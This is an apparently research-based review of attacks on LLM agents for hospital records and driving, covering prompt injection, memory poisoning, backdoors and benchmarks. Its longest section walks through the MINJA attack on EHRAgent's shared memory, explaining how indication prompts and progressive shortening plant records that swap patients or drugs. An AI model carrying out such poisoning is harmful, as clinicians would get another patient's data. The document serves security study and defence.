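# Security of LLM Agents in Health Records and Autonomous Driving: Attacks and Domain Benchmarks

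## How LLM agents work and where an attacker can reach them

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) plans steps and carries them out through tools, code or controls. The model itself produces only text, which other software turns into actions such as querying a database, sending a message or steering a vehicle. Since 2023, researchers have built such agents for hospital records and driving, and have attacked them in controlled tests to learn how they fail. In both settings, a wrong action can harm someone who has never interacted with the agent, such as a patient or a pedestrian.

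A nurse might ask a records agent how long a patient's last hospital stay was. The answer is in the patient's electronic health record (EHR), a digital medical history that hospitals usually keep in many linked database tables. An agent driving a car might have to decide whether to brake for something in the road ahead.

### One request through the loop

*The Emerged Security and Privacy of LLM Agent* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent's work as a cycle of perception, thought and action, in which the agent gathers information, forms a plan, executes it, observes the result and repeats. *EHRAgent* (2024) presents an agent that answers questions about hospital records by writing code. In the nurse's case, the agent puts her question into the model's input together with descriptions of the hospital's tables and columns. In a step called retrieval, it then searches its long-term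 memory, a store of past requests and their solutions, for the questions most like hers and copies them, with their solutions, into the input. The model uses this input to write a short program that finds the patient, finds the latest admission and subtracts the admission date from the discharge date.

The agent runs the program. If it crashes, the agent sends the error message back to the model, which revises the code. This repeats until the program works or the agent reaches a fixed step limit. The nurse gets a number or an error message. An agent with a growing memory can then save her question and the code as a new record to use when someone asks a similar question.

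A driving agent goes through the same stages. Its input is camera images and other sensor readings. A memory record pairs an earlier traffic situation with a path for the car, as in Agent-Driver (2023). The agent's tools are functions for tasks such as detecting objects, and its output is a path for the next few seconds, with or without braking. In some driving systems, a single vision-language model (VLM), which takes both images and text as input, carries out most of these stages.

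Retrieval needs a closer look, because several attacks depend on it. A common method turns each request into a vector, a list of numbers, and measures how nearly two vectors point in the same direction:

sim(q, qᵢ) = (q · qᵢ) / (‖q‖ ‖qᵢ‖)

Here q is the new request and qᵢ a stored one. The agent retrieves the K records with the highest values. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used K = 4 for EHRAgent and K = 1 for Agent-Driver in its tests. The formula does not take into account who wrote a record or whether its solution was right.

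### Why the model imitates its examples

A retrieved record in the input works as a demonstration, a worked example that the model tends to imitate. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) traces how this happens in three small open models (Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B). Gao and Gao showed each model a list of sentences labeled with invented words, then a new sentence to label. About twenty attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another, attach the class of each example sentence to the label that follows it. Some ninety heads in later layers compare the class of the new sentence with those stored classes and copy the matching label. When Gao and Gao swapped the two labels in the examples without changing the sentences, the model's answer switched too, because the invented labels had only the meaning the examples gave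 them. The experiment doesn't show whether the same heads do the copying when a model writes database code, which is a very different task from sorting sentences into two classes.

Xiong and colleagues tested agent memory in conditions closer to real use. They ran EHRAgent and Agent-Driver, mostly with GPT-4o-mini, through a long series of tasks and varied what the agents saved. The more closely a new request resembled a retrieved one, the more closely the new output resembled the old, which helps only if the old output was good. With a fixed memory of 100 correct examples, EHRAgent answered 16.9% of questions correctly. Accuracy fell to 13.0% when the agent saved every answer it produced and rose to 38.9% when it saved only answers that matched the known solution. Agent-Driver showed the same pattern. It produced acceptable paths 40.5% of the time with a fixed memory, 32.5% when it saved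 everything and 50.9% with strict selection.

The agents in these runs repeated their own mistakes without any attacker involved, which Xiong and colleagues call error propagation. Memory poisoning exploits the same tendency. The attacker gets harmful records into the agent's memory so that later requests retrieve them, and so chooses which mistake the agent will repeat.

### No firm line between data and instructions

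The parts of the model's input other than demonstrations are vulnerable to prompt injection, which is text that the model treats as an instruction although it comes from someone with no authority to give one. The injection is indirect when the text arrives in data that the agent reads, such as an instruction in a referral letter for the records agent to do something the nurse never asked for.

Mixing commands with data is an old fault. *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) compares it with the telephone network, which once carried its control signals on the same line as callers' voices, so that a whistle could operate the switch. Engineers solved this in the 1980s by moving the commands to a separate channel. Databases had a similar problem with SQL, the language programs use to query them. An attacker could type SQL into a web form, and the database would run it. Parameterised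 queries solved this by fixing the structure of the command before the user's words go in, so that the database can treat those words only as data.

That cure cannot be applied to language models. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), an essay for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a model handles all its input the same way, by predicting the next token, or fragment of text, from all the tokens so far. The nurse's question, the table descriptions, the retrieved records and the referral letter form a single sequence, though developers label its parts as coming from the user, a tool and so on, and train models to give the labels weight. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates such labels and warnings as useful practice but not a hard security boundary.

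In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined the internal activity of several models and found that a passage's style can outweigh its label. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads this activity, on identical passages under different labels, so that it could learn only the effect of the label. They then gave gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, a conversation about gardening labelled entirely as user text. For passages in the style of the model's own reasoning, the probe still assigned an average probability of 85% to "reasoning" and 2% to "user".

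Researchers disagree about how fully these attacks can be prevented. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) claims to prove mathematically that perfect prevention is impossible while instructions and data share one representation and nothing enforces their separation. The claimed result leaves room for new model designs and checks outside the model, and it does not estimate how often attacks succeed. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats separating instructions from data as an open research question, including in images, video and audio, which matters for a car whose camera picks up roadside writing. David C advises developers to assume that someone will confuse the model and to use ordinary code to limit what it can then do. One way to do this is with a guardrail, a separate check that allows or blocks an action before the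 agent takes it.

### Where an attacker can enter

*Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes malicious users, who interact with the agent directly, from external attackers, who tamper with something the agent depends on. The access attackers need varies considerably between entry points.

The most obvious way to attack an agent is through the user's request, because anyone who can address the agent can ask it for something the rules forbid. At the hospital, an attacker needs a staff account, either their own or a stolen one. If a car accepts spoken requests, sitting in it may be enough.

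An attacker without an account can reach the agent through the data it reads. Health records include referral letters, messages from patients and reports from other clinics, and a car may load map updates or traffic notices. The attacker must place text in one of these sources, and a later request must lead the agent to read it.

Both insiders and ordinary users may be able to corrupt an agent's stored memory. Someone with write access can insert records directly. A user without that access may still plant records by asking questions, if the agent saves its own past work; Li and colleagues mention this kind of corruption through repeated interaction. Planting records this way can harm other people only if they share the memory with the attacker.

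The tool library is the set of functions the agent can call, together with the descriptions the model uses to choose among them. An attacker can change it with write access to the code or control of an outside service that a function relies on, or can offer a harmful tool and wait for a developer to install it. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026), a review of 66 studies, also lists tools that are harmless when installed and turn malicious in an update. If someone has altered the function that subtracts dates, the nurse gets the wrong length of stay even though the model planned correctly.

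An attacker can influence an agent before it exists by contributing to the text or images on which developers train the model, or by publishing a finished model that they download. The attacker usually aims to plant a backdoor, which is behaviour set off by a particular phrase, object or pattern called the backdoor trigger. The model handles all other inputs normally. Once the agent is in service, the attacker only needs to make the trigger appear, which for a car could mean leaving an object beside the road. Harmful memory records can also hold a backdoor if the trigger makes the agent retrieve them.

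An attacker can change a car's input without computer access by putting a sign, a sticker or a projected image within view of its camera. The attacker needs physical access to a place the car will pass, and usually some knowledge of how the car's model responds to images. The nurse's agent has no camera, but an agent that reads scanned documents also takes in images, including anything an attacker has put on the page.

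### What an attack can damage

Computer security sorts harms into loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality is lost when information reaches someone with no right to it. For example, the records agent might show a patient's diagnosis to a clerk not involved in that patient's care, or the driving agent might reveal stored journeys that let a stranger work out where the owner lives.

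Integrity is lost when data or actions are no longer correct. The nurse asks for one patient's length of stay and receives another's. The car fails to brake for a pedestrian, or brakes hard on a motorway when the road ahead is clear and a lorry is behind it. These failures can be hard to notice because a wrong length of stay can still look plausible.

An agent loses availability when it stops being useful. An attacker might make the records agent's code fail repeatedly until the agent reaches its step limit and returns an error, or make the car detect obstacles everywhere so that it never leaves its parking space. Baek and colleagues add physical safety as a separate property for agents that act on the physical world, because a fully authorized action can still injure someone.

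### Benchmarks and attack success rates

A task benchmark tests whether an agent does its job when no attacker is present. The accuracy figures from Xiong and colleagues are task scores. For EHRAgent, they counted answers that matched a known solution, and for Agent-Driver, they counted paths that stayed, on average, within a set distance of the correct path. An agent with a backdoor can do well on such a test because none of the test cases contains the trigger. A security benchmark tests whether the agent resists an attacker or keeps to its permissions. It needs to include a task score too, since an agent that refuses every request would defeat every attack. AgentDojo, a general security benchmark built around office tools such as email and banking, reports both security and task scores.

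Security tests usually measure the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test cases in which the attack achieves its goal. Each study defines that goal for itself. Baek and colleagues distinguish three levels of success: the model's text changes, the agent's plan or chosen action changes, or something outside the agent verifiably changes. For the car, the model might write that the road is clear, the planner might select a path without braking, or the car might actually drive on. A test that examines only the model's text can yield a high ASR for an attack that a later check would have blocked.

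The rate also depends on the threat model, a statement of what the attacker can see and change and what they want. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) liken careless use of these rates to a clinical trial that compares two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under the old one. Both numbers may be accurate, but comparing them doesn't show which drug works better. They say two rates should be compared only if they rest on comparable goals and conditions, and if the judge, the person or program that decides whether an attack succeeded, measures what the study claims to measure.

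An attack's reported success rate also depends on how researchers count repeated tries. An attack that works 10% of the time has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, chance of working at least once in ten independent tries, so its rate could be reported as either 10% or 65%. The route an attack takes can change the result even more. Li and colleagues tested commercial web agents, including Anthropic's Computer Use, by trying to make an agent enter private data such as credit card numbers on a fraudulent website. The agent entered the data in 10 of 10 trials when it reached the site through a Reddit post, but in none of 10 when the researchers gave it the site's address directly.

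## EHRAgent and how it is tested on hospital records

Researchers who study attacks on records agents have repeatedly targeted EHRAgent, which Wenqi Shi and colleagues published in 2024. The team built it for clinicians who would otherwise need a data engineer's help with questions that go beyond the fixed searches most record systems offer. The evaluation in *EHRAgent* tests how well the agent completes tasks and does not include an attacker.

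### From a question to working code

In one published example, the question is how long patient 28020's last hospital stay was. Before writing any code, the model makes notes on where the answer is likely to be, using a general description of the database and a description of each table's columns. Here, the admissions table contains everything needed. Counting the patients who received aspirin after a certain catheter procedure requires several tables. Drugs are in the prescriptions table, but procedures appear only as codes, so the model must look up the code in a separate dictionary table, use it to find hospital admissions, and use the admissions to find patients.

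The agent then searches its long-term memory for the four solved questions most similar to the new one. The published version doesn't compare vectors. It uses the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. Turning "dose" into "noses" takes two edits, replacing the d with an n and adding an s, so the distance is 2. The agent scores each stored question qᵢ against the new question q as

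sim(q, qᵢ) = −lev(q, qᵢ)

and keeps the four highest scores, which belong to the four smallest distances.

This measure depends only on spelling. "Patient 28020" and "patient 28021" are one edit apart although they are different people, while two differently worded questions about the same stay can be dozens of edits apart. The closest match is therefore often the same question about a different patient. In one example, a clinician asks how many times a patient had a particular lab test last month. None of the four examples that Shi and colleagues wrote by hand involves counting, but all four that the agent retrieves from memory do. The retrieved examples give the model a much better pattern to copy, but they also put the identification numbers of four other patients into its input.

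Next, the model writes a Python program. Its input now contains the table descriptions, its own notes, the four retrieved examples, the question and a list of tools. The tools load a table, filter its rows, read or total a column, do arithmetic, calculate dates and run SQL. For patient 28020, the program loads the admissions table and filters it, then runs an SQL query that fetches the admission and discharge times of the most recent stay. The loading and filtering are unnecessary because the SQL query does the whole search. The program then converts both times into dates and subtracts one from the other. ReAct, an older method in which the model calls one tool at a time without writing a program, failed on the same question. It tried to use the column-reading tool for the subtraction, got the same error twice and stopped.

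EHRAgent runs its program on the local machine. If the program crashes, the agent collects the error's type, message and location, and asks the model in a separate request for the most likely cause. The agent adds the explanation to the main conversation, where the model rewrites the code. Shi and colleagues call this "rubber duck" debugging, after programmers' habit of explaining a fault aloud to a toy duck. They added it because models given only the error message tended to make small changes without finding the underlying problem. In one comparison, another agent kept rewording a failed search, while EHRAgent identified that the search was case-sensitive. The agent stops after at most ten rounds.

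When the code succeeds, the agent stores it in memory with the question.

### Three sets of questions about real patients

Shi and colleagues tested the agent on three public collections. MIMIC-III contains the records of 38,597 critical care patients treated at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center between 2001 and 2012. eICU covers more than 200,000 admissions to critical care units across the United States in 2014 and 2015. Both omit names and other identifying details. The questions for these two come from EHRSQL, an earlier benchmark built with input from more than 200 hospital staff. TREQS also uses MIMIC-III data but arranges it in only five tables, which are much longer, and a program generated its questions from templates.

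The success rate is the share of questions the agent answers correctly. The completion rate is the share of questions for which it produces code that runs to the end, whether or not the answer is right. All results in the table use the June 2023 version of GPT-4, and the last row gives the best result among nine competing methods on each collection.

| | MIMIC-III | eICU | TREQS |
|---|---|---|---|
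| Questions | 580 | 580 | 996 |
| Tables in the database | 17 | 10 | 5 |
| Average tables needed per question | 2.52 | 1.74 | 1.48 |
| EHRAgent, success rate | 59.0% | 53.1% | 69.7% |
| EHRAgent, completion rate | 85.9% | 91.7% | 88.0% |
| Best competitor, success rate | 39.1% (Self-Debugging) | 40.7% (AutoGen) | 40.1% (Self-Debugging) |

Self-Debugging has the model explain its code and examine the results of running it. AutoGen sets up a conversation between a model that writes code and a program that executes it, and EHRAgent is built on AutoGen's software. All the methods had the same table descriptions, tool definitions and starting examples, so EHRAgent's lead of 12 to 30 percentage points is fairly good evidence for its design. The absolute scores are now out of date, and they depended heavily on the model. With GPT-3.5-turbo, EHRAgent's success rate on MIMIC-III was 34.3%.

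For a hospital, the gap between the two rates matters more than the lead. On MIMIC-III, about 27 of every 100 questions, or nearly a third of those completed, ended with code that ran normally and gave a wrong answer. In one kind of mistake, the code totalled the cost of a hospital visit by selecting on the patient's number instead of the admission's number, so the total included the patient's other visits. The clinician would see a plausible sum and no error message. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that in clinical work an admitted failure is usually better than a wrong answer. But their test doesn't reward the agent for recognising that a record doesn't exist, because they removed every question whose correct query returned nothing.

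### What memory and debugging contribute

Shi and colleagues also removed one component at a time and reran the MIMIC-III questions. The success rate fell from 59.0% to 51.7% without long-term memory, to 42.9% without debugging by explanation, and to 33.7% without the notes about tables. It was lowest, at 24.6%, when the model planned in ordinary language instead of code.

Memory contributes the least of the four components, but attackers later used it the most. Based on these figures, a developer worried about poisoning could switch memory off and lose about seven points.

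The gain also depends on what the agent saves. In the main experiment, it kept only solutions that matched the known answer. A working hospital has no known answers to check against, so Shi and colleagues also tested a version that saved every solution that ran to completion, right or wrong. Its overall success rate was 53.2%, barely better than with no memory. This version beat the original on the easiest questions, with 76.8% against 71.6%, but scored only 34.5% on the hardest ones, compared with 42.7% for an agent without memory. The wrong examples did the most damage on the questions where the model most needed guidance. The later runs by Xiong and colleagues with GPT-4o-mini showed the same weakness.

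### Why EHRAgent became a security testbed

Several features that help the agent answer questions can also be useful to an attacker. The most powerful is that it runs whatever code the model writes, and this code isn't limited to the agent's listed tools. The program for patient 28020, for example, imports Python's own date library although the agent has a date tool. Python can also delete files or open network connections. A hospital could contain this by running the code in an isolated environment with a read-only database account, but the published design includes neither measure.

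EHRAgent also uses a single memory for all requests. Its records don't name the user who asked, and the agent doesn't separate one user's examples from another's. Sharing memory this way makes sense if the aim is to learn from everyone's successes, but the MINJA attack exploits it by planting records through an ordinary user's questions.

Because the agent retrieves records by similarity, it will reuse a planted record when someone asks a question worded like it. Clinical questions are often worded alike, so an attacker who can guess the usual phrasing can roughly predict which requests will retrieve the record. AgentPoison, an attack on both EHRAgent and a driving agent, goes further by optimising a trigger phrase that makes the agent retrieve the planted records.

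EHRAgent also does not check who is asking. Its inputs are the question, the database and its descriptions, the tools and the memory, so a receptionist and a consultant who typed the same question would get the same answer. The privacy statement in *EHRAgent* addresses the rules for research data instead. Shi and colleagues arranged with Microsoft, which hosted the model, that its staff would not review the patient information they sent. Later researchers designed tests around the missing check. EICU-AC tests whether a guardrail can keep users to the tables their role allows, and memory-extraction attacks test whether an agent can be made to reveal what earlier users asked.

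EHRAgent is also convenient to study because its code is public and its questions come with correct answers, so researchers can measure whether an attack works and whether the agent still does its ordinary job. But not all studies use the same version. Some replace GPT-4 with another model, and some compare records by vectors instead of edit distance, which changes what an attacker must do to have a record retrieved. A success rate against EHRAgent therefore applies to one model and one memory set-up. It also applies to a research prototype, without the logins, permissions and audit logs that a hospital would normally add.

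### MedAgentBench and agents that place orders

EHRAgent's tests only require it to find information. Clinicians also order medical tests and prescribe drugs, and an agent that can do these things can harm a patient directly. *MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025), developed at Stanford University, tests such agents on 300 tasks in ten categories, based on the records of 100 real patients with identifying details removed.

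The agents reach these records through FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard for exchanging health data. FHIR treats each lab result, diagnosis or prescription as a separate item called a resource. A program reads resources with GET web requests and creates them with POST requests. In *PhysicianBench*, Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues (2026) note that major record vendors such as Epic and Oracle Health support the standard, whereas EHRAgent works directly on tables whose layout differs between hospitals.

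In one MedAgentBench task, the agent must check a patient's potassium and, if it is low, order replacement potassium and a blood test for the next morning. The dose is 10 milliequivalents for every 0.1 below 3.5, so the agent should order 30 milliequivalents for a reading of 3.2 and nothing for a reading of 4.1.

Stanford ML Group's *What is MedAgentBench?* lists the original scores of twelve models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 had the highest overall score, 69.7%, completing 85.3% of the tasks that only required reading and 54.0% of those that involved an action. Gemini 1.5 Pro did best on the action tasks, completing 71.3%.

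Scores rose quickly after that, partly through better software around the model. In *MedAgentBench v2*, Chen, Postelnik and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a new system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), a calculator and ready-made functions so that it no longer had to compose web requests. It completed 91.0% of the tasks. They then added a memory built from the agent's failures, which raised the score to 98.0%. Unlike EHRAgent, this agent turns a past failure into a written rule and adds it to the system prompt. Under one such rule, the agent had to treat a missing result for HbA1c, a blood test used in diabetes care, as if it were more than a year old and order a new test. The rule was correct for this benchmark, but a harmful rule in the system prompt could influence orders for every later patient.

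*Cura 1T* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent MedAgentBench scores, from July 2026: 94.0% for the Cura 1T medical model, 93.7% for Claude Opus 4.8, 91.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 89.4% for GPT-5.5. Cura 1T's lead over Claude is about one task in 300. Chen, Qi and colleagues work for Actava AI, which developed the model, and they used MedAgentBench results to decide which training rounds to keep, although they excluded the test examples from the training data. They also used a different test program from the one behind the 2025 scores, so the rise since then doesn't come from better models alone.

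A score above 90% is limited evidence that an agent can place orders safely. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Order*, explain that the original benchmark never sends an agent's order to the record system. It checks that the order is in a readable format, tells the agent that the order succeeded and grades the transcript. Across 1,000 runs, their agents issued 189 requests for tests or services, and none of them appeared in the record system afterwards. Some orders used an address that the real server would have rejected, but the agent was still told that they had succeeded.

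Bellibatlu and colleagues also repeated each of 50 tasks five times with identical inputs. They used two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, compressed to run on local hardware. With Llama set to allow some randomness, 43 tasks led to at least one order, and in all 43 the orders differed between runs. In 28 of them, the clinical content differed, such as the dose or the substance to be measured. Larger models may well be more consistent, but a wrong order can appear without any tampering, so a security test needs repeated runs without the attack for comparison.

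Newer benchmarks are harder and closer to clinical work. PhysicianBench has 100 tasks based on real consultations between primary care doctors and specialists, with an average of 27 tool calls each. Its record system carries out the agent's orders, and a grading program then checks the record for them. GPT-5.5 completed 46% of the tasks in a single attempt, but succeeded in all three of three attempts on only 28%. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 32% in a single attempt. *HealthAgentBench* (2026) adds medical images and free text, and the strongest agent, Claude Code with Opus 5.5, scored 57.3%. *FHIR-AgentBench* (Lee, Bach and colleagues, 2026) tests only reading and has agents answer 2,931 clinical questions using FHIR data.

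All of these are task benchmarks, like the one for EHRAgent. MedAgentBench would need considerable additions to serve as a security test. Jiang and colleagues state that its environment has no security implementation, so there are no permissions for an agent to violate. The original version also doesn't execute orders, so researchers could use it to detect that an attacker had changed the agent's chosen action, but not that a false prescription had reached a patient's record.

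### Records agents in use

Commercial products have begun to connect language models to health records, and some have different users from EHRAgent. Anthropic launched Claude for Healthcare in January 2026. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic unveils Claude for Healthcare and expands life science features* that a partnership with the start-up HealthEx lets patients use Claude to ask about their own records. EHRAgent, by contrast, answers questions about anyone in the database. A service limited to one patient's record gives an attacker less opportunity to swap patients or extract another person's data, provided the limit is enforced outside the model.

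Anthropic offers hospitals and insurers connectors, ready-made links to sources such as the US register of healthcare providers and the medical literature database PubMed. It also supplies packaged instructions for building software with FHIR, and a sample set for reviewing prior authorisations, the approvals that insurers require before some treatments. These tools are for administrative and development work as much as for searching records. Banner Health, an American hospital group, has more than 22,000 clinical providers on its Claude platform, according to R&D World. That figure covers access to the platform and doesn't measure how many clinicians use it to query patient records.

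Commercial products also access data differently from EHRAgent. A connector or FHIR interface offers a defined set of requests, each of which its operator can grant or refuse, while EHRAgent lets the model write its own code to query the raw tables. An attack that depends on the model running its own code, or on memory shared between users, will work against a commercial product only if that product has the same feature. Text from outside sources is harder to avoid, since even patients who ask only about their own records may have letters and reports in them that other people wrote.

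## Swapping patients through EHRAgent's shared memory

A clinician who asks EHRAgent for one patient's prescriptions can receive another patient's because of questions a colleague asked earlier. Dong, Xu and colleagues demonstrated this attack, called MINJA, in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025, revised February 2026). The attacker is an ordinary user who types questions and reads the answers. AgentPoison's attacker writes records into memory directly, but MINJA's attacker has no direct access to the memory and cannot change what other users type.

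The attacker chooses a victim patient and a target patient. When a colleague later asks anything about the victim, the attacker wants the agent to run the same search on the target's record instead. Questions about other patients should still work as before, so that nobody notices.

### How the agent comes to write the false record

Each record in EHRAgent's memory contains a question, the model's notes on where to find the data, and the code. The user supplies only the question, and the model writes the rest. The attacker wants a record in which an ordinary question about one patient, the victim, is followed by notes and code that look up another, the target. The model would not normally write these, because nothing in the question connects the two patients.

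The bridging step is a false statement, placed at the start of the notes, that the hospital now keeps the victim's data under the target's number. Dong et al. keep it general because the attacker can't know what the colleague will ask. When the agent later retrieves the record as a demonstration, the model tends to begin its new notes with the same statement and then write code for the wrong patient.

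The attacker gets the bridging step into the notes by adding an indication prompt to the question. This short text presents the change of number as a fact about the database. The model repeats the claim in its notes and writes code to match. The indication prompt is a prompt injection because a user has no authority to decide where the hospital stores patient records.

A colleague's question is less likely to retrieve the resulting record, because the record's question still contains the added text. In progressive shortening, the attacker repeats the question, removing another piece of that text each time. The agent retrieves the nearly identical record from the previous round, and the model copies its bridging step even though less of the text prompting that step remains. For patient numbers, four cuts leave only the ordinary question. Someone who checked the questions in memory would find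 nothing odd about this last record.

Each round can leave a record in memory, so 15 attack questions in five versions each can leave up to 75 poisoned records. The shortening mattered less than the design suggests. On three eICU pairs, leaving it out lowered the share of successful injections from 93.3% to 75.6%, but the attack still worked on 82.2% of later questions, compared with 87.8% with full shortening. *InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a later attack that needs only one interaction with the agent, and tests it on small open models.

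MINJA also depends on which solutions the agent saves. EHRAgent originally saved only solutions that matched a known answer, so it would normally reject code that looked up the wrong patient. Dong and colleagues had the agent save every solution instead.

### Results with GPT-4

Dong and colleagues ran the attack on EHRAgent with GPT-4, using nine victim-target pairs for each of two collections, MIMIC-III and eICU. The memory started with four correct records. For each pair, the attacker's 15 questions arrived in random order among 50 benign queries from other users that never mentioned the victim. For each question, the agent retrieved four records from memory by comparing questions as vectors. Afterwards, they asked 30 new questions that mentioned the victim.

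The paper reports an injection success rate, which is the share of attack questions for which the agent produced the intended false reasoning. It also reports an attack success rate, which is the share of the 30 later questions for which the agent did so again without prompting from the attacker.

| | MIMIC-III | eICU |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker swapped | Patient numbers | Medications |
| Injection success | 95.6% | 98.5% |
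| Attack success | 57.0% | 90.0% |
| Lowest and highest attack success for a pair | 43.3%, 76.7% | 86.7%, 96.7% |
| Average change in accuracy on other questions | −0.7 points | 0.0 points |

Injecting malicious records into the shared memory is easier than getting a colleague's question to retrieve them, because the attacker writes the injecting question and can follow it with near copies. A colleague's question may be about something else and retrieve other records.

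The attack success rate measures changes in the agent's reasoning, or changed plans in Baek and colleagues' terms, whether or not the agent would otherwise have answered the question correctly. Some of these plans may have led to code that crashed, in which case the clinician would have seen an error message instead of another patient's data.

Accuracy on questions that didn't mention the victim (last row of the table) hardly changed on average, although it moved by up to 13 points for individual pairs, each tested on only 30 questions. So a hospital that tracked the agent's overall accuracy would probably miss the attack.

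### Why the two collections differ

The 90.0% figure comes from the eICU runs, in which the attacker replaced one medication with another, so that a question about a blood pressure drug, for example, returned data on a different drug. The attacker swapped patients only in the MIMIC-III runs, so the 90.0% figure isn't evidence about swapping patients. The two sets of runs differ both in their data and in what the attacker swapped.

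Dong and colleagues attribute the gap to the MIMIC-III questions, which are short and worded much the same from patient to patient. A question about the victim's first recorded weight may therefore resemble the same question about someone else more closely than it resembles a poisoned question about the victim's hospital costs. The agent then retrieves correct records about other people. The kind of swap probably also widens the gap, because a patient number is only a few digits, while a full drug name with its dose takes up much of the question and makes all questions about that drug look alike.

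If this is right, more questions about other patients should weaken the attack on MIMIC-III and make little difference on eICU. Dong and colleagues found roughly this pattern when they varied the number of benign queries for three pairs in each dataset.

| Benign queries | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III, injection success | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.3% | 82.2% |
| MIMIC-III, attack success | 68.9% | 61.1% | 44.4% | 31.1% |
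| eICU, injection success | 95.6% | 95.6% | 91.1% | 93.3% |
| eICU, attack success | 95.6% | 87.8% | 82.2% | 88.9% |

Dong and colleagues write that injection success stays above 90% throughout, but they report 82.2% for MIMIC-III with 100 benign queries. The attack on patient numbers was still weakening at the end of the tested range, and a busy hospital would pass 100 questions quickly. But the attacker asked the same 15 questions in every run, and under the threat model an attacker could ask more over time.

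### A retest with correct records already in memory

In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (January 2026), Sunil, Sinha and colleagues reported much lower success against a records agent that already had some history. They used one victim-target pair, one test question about the length of a patient's last intensive care stay, and 50 differently worded indication prompts. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini or Llama-3.1-8B. Like the published EHRAgent, it retrieved three records by edit distance instead of comparing vectors.

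They began with an empty memory, so the agent could retrieve only what the attacker had planted. They then repeated the attack with six correct records in place. Four were general health questions, and two were other questions about the victim. In further runs they doubled the number of attack questions and let the agent retrieve more records.

| Earlier records | Attack questions | Records retrieved | GPT-4o-mini, attack success | Llama-3.1-8B, attack success |
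|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 | 62% | 52.94% |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 6.67% | 0% |
| 6 | 4 | 5 | 20% | 13.33% |
| 6 | 4 | 10 | 38% | 27.27% |

Doubling the attack questions while still retrieving three records made no significant difference.

The number of trials behind these percentages is unclear. A rate of 6.67% isn't a whole number of successes out of 50, so some runs must have dropped out or Sunil and colleagues must have counted them differently. They also describe the data as MIMIC-III, although the patient numbers are in eICU's format. The fall from 62% to under 7% still doesn't look like chance, but the exact values deserve little weight.

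With the six records in place, injection success fell from 100% to 26.67% for GPT-4o-mini but stayed at 99.95% for Llama, even though Llama never used the wrong patient. Sunil and colleagues attribute GPT-4o-mini's drop to the agent retrieving fewer of the poisoned records. Dong and colleagues don't count retrieval by a later question as part of injection success, so the two papers' injection rates shouldn't be compared.

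### Whether it matters whose records they are

Sunil and colleagues conclude that correct records about the victim protect the agent. Comparing their results with those for MINJA makes this plausible. Dong and colleagues tested MINJA on an agent with more than 50 harmless records, none of them about the victim, and the patient swap still worked 57.0% of the time. When Sunil and colleagues gave the agent six records, two of them about the victim, the attack almost always failed. The number of records alone can't explain the difference, because the attack did worse against the smaller memory.

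But the retest added all six correct records together, so the effect of the two about the victim can't be separated from that of the four general ones. The attack was also smaller, with two attack questions against six correct records, a ratio of one to three, whereas MINJA could leave up to 75 poisoned records against 54 harmless ones.

MINJA keeps shortening the indication prompt until the stored question is completely clean, but in the example that Sunil and colleagues give, both attack questions still carry part of the prompt, and the clean question comes only as the test. The leftover text is about 100 characters long, and edit distance counts each added character as one edit, so the poisoned question is about 100 edits from the clean one. The distance between two texts can never exceed the length of the longer one, so any ordinary question of up to about 100 characters is at least as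 close to the clean question as the poisoned one is, whichever patient it concerns. Six such questions would be more than enough to fill three places. Some of the 50 wordings are shorter, which may be why a few attacks succeeded.

The run with ten retrieved records shows more clearly how correct examples affect the model once they are in its input, because there was room for all six earlier records and all four poisoned ones. GPT-4o-mini still followed the poisoned records only 38% of the time, against 62% when it had no correct examples. On these figures, correct records help partly by keeping poisoned ones out of the input and partly by giving the model a better pattern to copy. The second effect could well be stronger when the example uses the victim's real number, but the retest doesn't show this.

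Some evidence suggests that records about other patients can also protect the victim. On MIMIC-III, 100 benign queries unrelated to the victim reduced MINJA's success to 31.1%. Even an earlier attack on a different patient lowered success for one MIMIC-III pair from 50.0% to 30.0%. Protection seems to depend on whether correct records resemble the colleague's question more closely than the poisoned ones do. A record can be similar because it involves the same patient or the same request, and which matters more depends on the retrieval method. To settle this, researchers would have to run the full attack with a fixed number of earlier records and vary only how many concern the victim.

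Sunil and colleagues argue that real hospital systems, with millions of records, would be very hard to attack this way. Six records are too few to support that conclusion. However large the memory is, it holds no earlier questions about a newly admitted patient, and an attacker who knows about the admission can ask the first one. The medication swaps on eICU still worked 88.9% of the time after 100 benign queries.

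### Detectors and trust scores

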